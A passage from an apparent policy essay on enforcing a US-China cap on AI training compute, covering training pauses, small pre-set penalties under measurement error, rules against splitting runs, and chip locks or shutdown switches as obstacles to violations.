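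One alternative to a falling cap is to allow no training at all for a time. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for restraining American companies, suggests that the government could require them to use all their compute for inference during a temporary pause. Companies would then have no training limit to stay just under, and there would be no cap to revise. Inspectors would still have to tell training from inference, and a company could use the pause to have its models write training data for later.

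### Small penalties, set in advance

The Iran deal's main penalty was the return of all UN sanctions, and European governments held it back for six years while Iran's breaches grew. A penalty that severe is hard to justify for a stockpile 1% over its limit. The draft treaty has the same problem because it does not match its responses, which range from extra monitoring and loss of hardware to sanctions, sabotage and military strikes, to the size of a breach. Its executive council also decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself or a surprise inspection of its own territory. Its rival would then have to act alone or do nothing.

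A treaty could instead set a small penalty in advance that applies unless both states agree to waive it. For example, a state might lose twice its excess from the next year's training allowance, so a run of 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP would reduce that allowance by 10^23 FLOP. The rival could then respond without starting a crisis over a five percent excess. In the earlier example of ten slices, the rival let an isolated slice pass because retaliating would have lost it 10 and saved it only 7.5 on average. If imposing a routine penalty lost it 5 and worked equally well, it would respond to the first slice.

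This works for open breaches, but hidden ones are harder to deter because of measurement error. With the error factor of 1.3 used earlier, inspectors who penalise readings above 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP are wrong about 2.5% of runs that stop exactly at the cap. If q is the chance that inspectors flag an overrun, a penalty deters it only if

(q − 0.025) × penalty > excess compute.

| Overrun | Chance of a flag (q) | Excess compute (FLOP) | Smallest penalty that deters (FLOP) |
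|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 5 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 20% | 27.5% | 2 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^23 |
| 50% | 86% | 5 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 |

The smallest overrun takes the largest penalty to deter, because inspectors can hardly distinguish it from compliance. The penalty would have to exceed the loss of one and a half full runs, and an honest state training at the cap would wrongly receive it once in forty runs. No sensible government would accept that. Honest states could reduce the risk by training below the cap. At 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the chance of a false flag falls to about 0.3%, but the state gives up a tenth of its allowance.

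Better meters would solve most of this problem. With meters accurate to within 2%, inspectors would catch nearly every 5% overrun, and a penalty slightly larger than the excess would be enough. Until then, inspectors should be able to undo any automatic penalty. For example, a suspicious reading might suspend approval for the state's next run until inspectors had checked the logs and rerun part of the job. This would delay an honest state by a few weeks, while a state that had cheated would have to falsify its records or accept a real penalty. Automatic loss of compute is better reserved for large excesses and breaches the state admits.

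Governments could also impose penalties outside AI in small steps, such as by suspending trade benefits a little at a time. Tariff cuts are one possible example. The September 2026 summit that created the AI safety channel also produced a vow to keep working on cuts covering $30 billion of goods, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Salib also favours some economic and technological leverage, urging the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", but to bring China into a mutual deal rather than to punish a small breach of one.

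The two sides need a way to question each other before imposing any penalty. Under the draft, a state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. That is fast enough to resolve questions about a cluster crash or a disagreement over counting, but too slow to stop a training run at a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, which could reach the cap in three days. The new American-Chinese incident channel might carry such questions, but disputes over a compute cap would also need technical staff to compare measurements.

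### Moves that break no number

Penalties for exceeding a numerical limit don't apply to a state that divides a run into parts that each stay within it. Drafters could extend the draft's ban on breaking up clusters to training, perhaps by forbidding states to divide, relabel or relocate a run to escape a limit that would otherwise apply. The rival could then treat four linked runs of 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP each as a breach.

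Since a foreign government's purpose is hard to prove, the clause would need to presume that runs building on the same parameters are one project once their total compute exceeds the cap, unless the state shows that they are separate. This would burden some honest developers, because many unrelated products start from the same open model and their makers would have to open their records. The wording should be narrow. If the clause forbade anything contrary to the spirit of the treaty, a suspicious government could use it against any efficient laboratory, much as the Reagan administration used doubtful seismic readings against the Soviet Union.

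### Leaving the escalation to the other side

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass advises defenders to make the aggressor decide whether to start a crisis, by putting obstacles in place beforehand and relying less on threats of military retaliation afterwards. One of his examples is NATO's 2016 decision to send battalions to Poland and the Baltic states. He thinks the deployment helps most if the troops strengthen local defences and do not merely serve as a tripwire.

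Requiring prior approval under a compute cap leaves somewhat less to gain from small violations. At a declared site, a state that wants to exceed the cap has to deceive the inspectors or expel them, and expelling them is a much clearer provocation than a reading five percent too high. Scher and colleagues mention stronger obstacles that they left out of their draft. Chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing the chips' licences, or each side could install a switch that permanently shut down the other's clusters. A state that wanted to continue would then have to disable these controls. The rival could stop the work without bombing anything, and could do so before the model was finished, when stopping it still achieves something.

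These locks don't exist yet in a form that would withstand a capable government. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing them would take two to five years, and chips at hidden sites would not have them. A shutdown switch would also let a rival cut off AI that hospitals, banks and armed forces had come to depend on, perhaps in a dispute unrelated to training. A meter that stopped a training run at the cap, with no remote control, would be easier for both governments to accept.

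Where obstacles fail, Maass recommends a range of punishments that are easier to carry out, such as economic measures, cyber operations or a similar move against some other interest of the aggressor. The simplest equivalent under a compute cap would be for the rival to train its own model five percent over the limit. That would be cheap and proportionate, and it would restore the balance between the two states, but it would also leave both above a cap they set because they thought larger models were dangerous.
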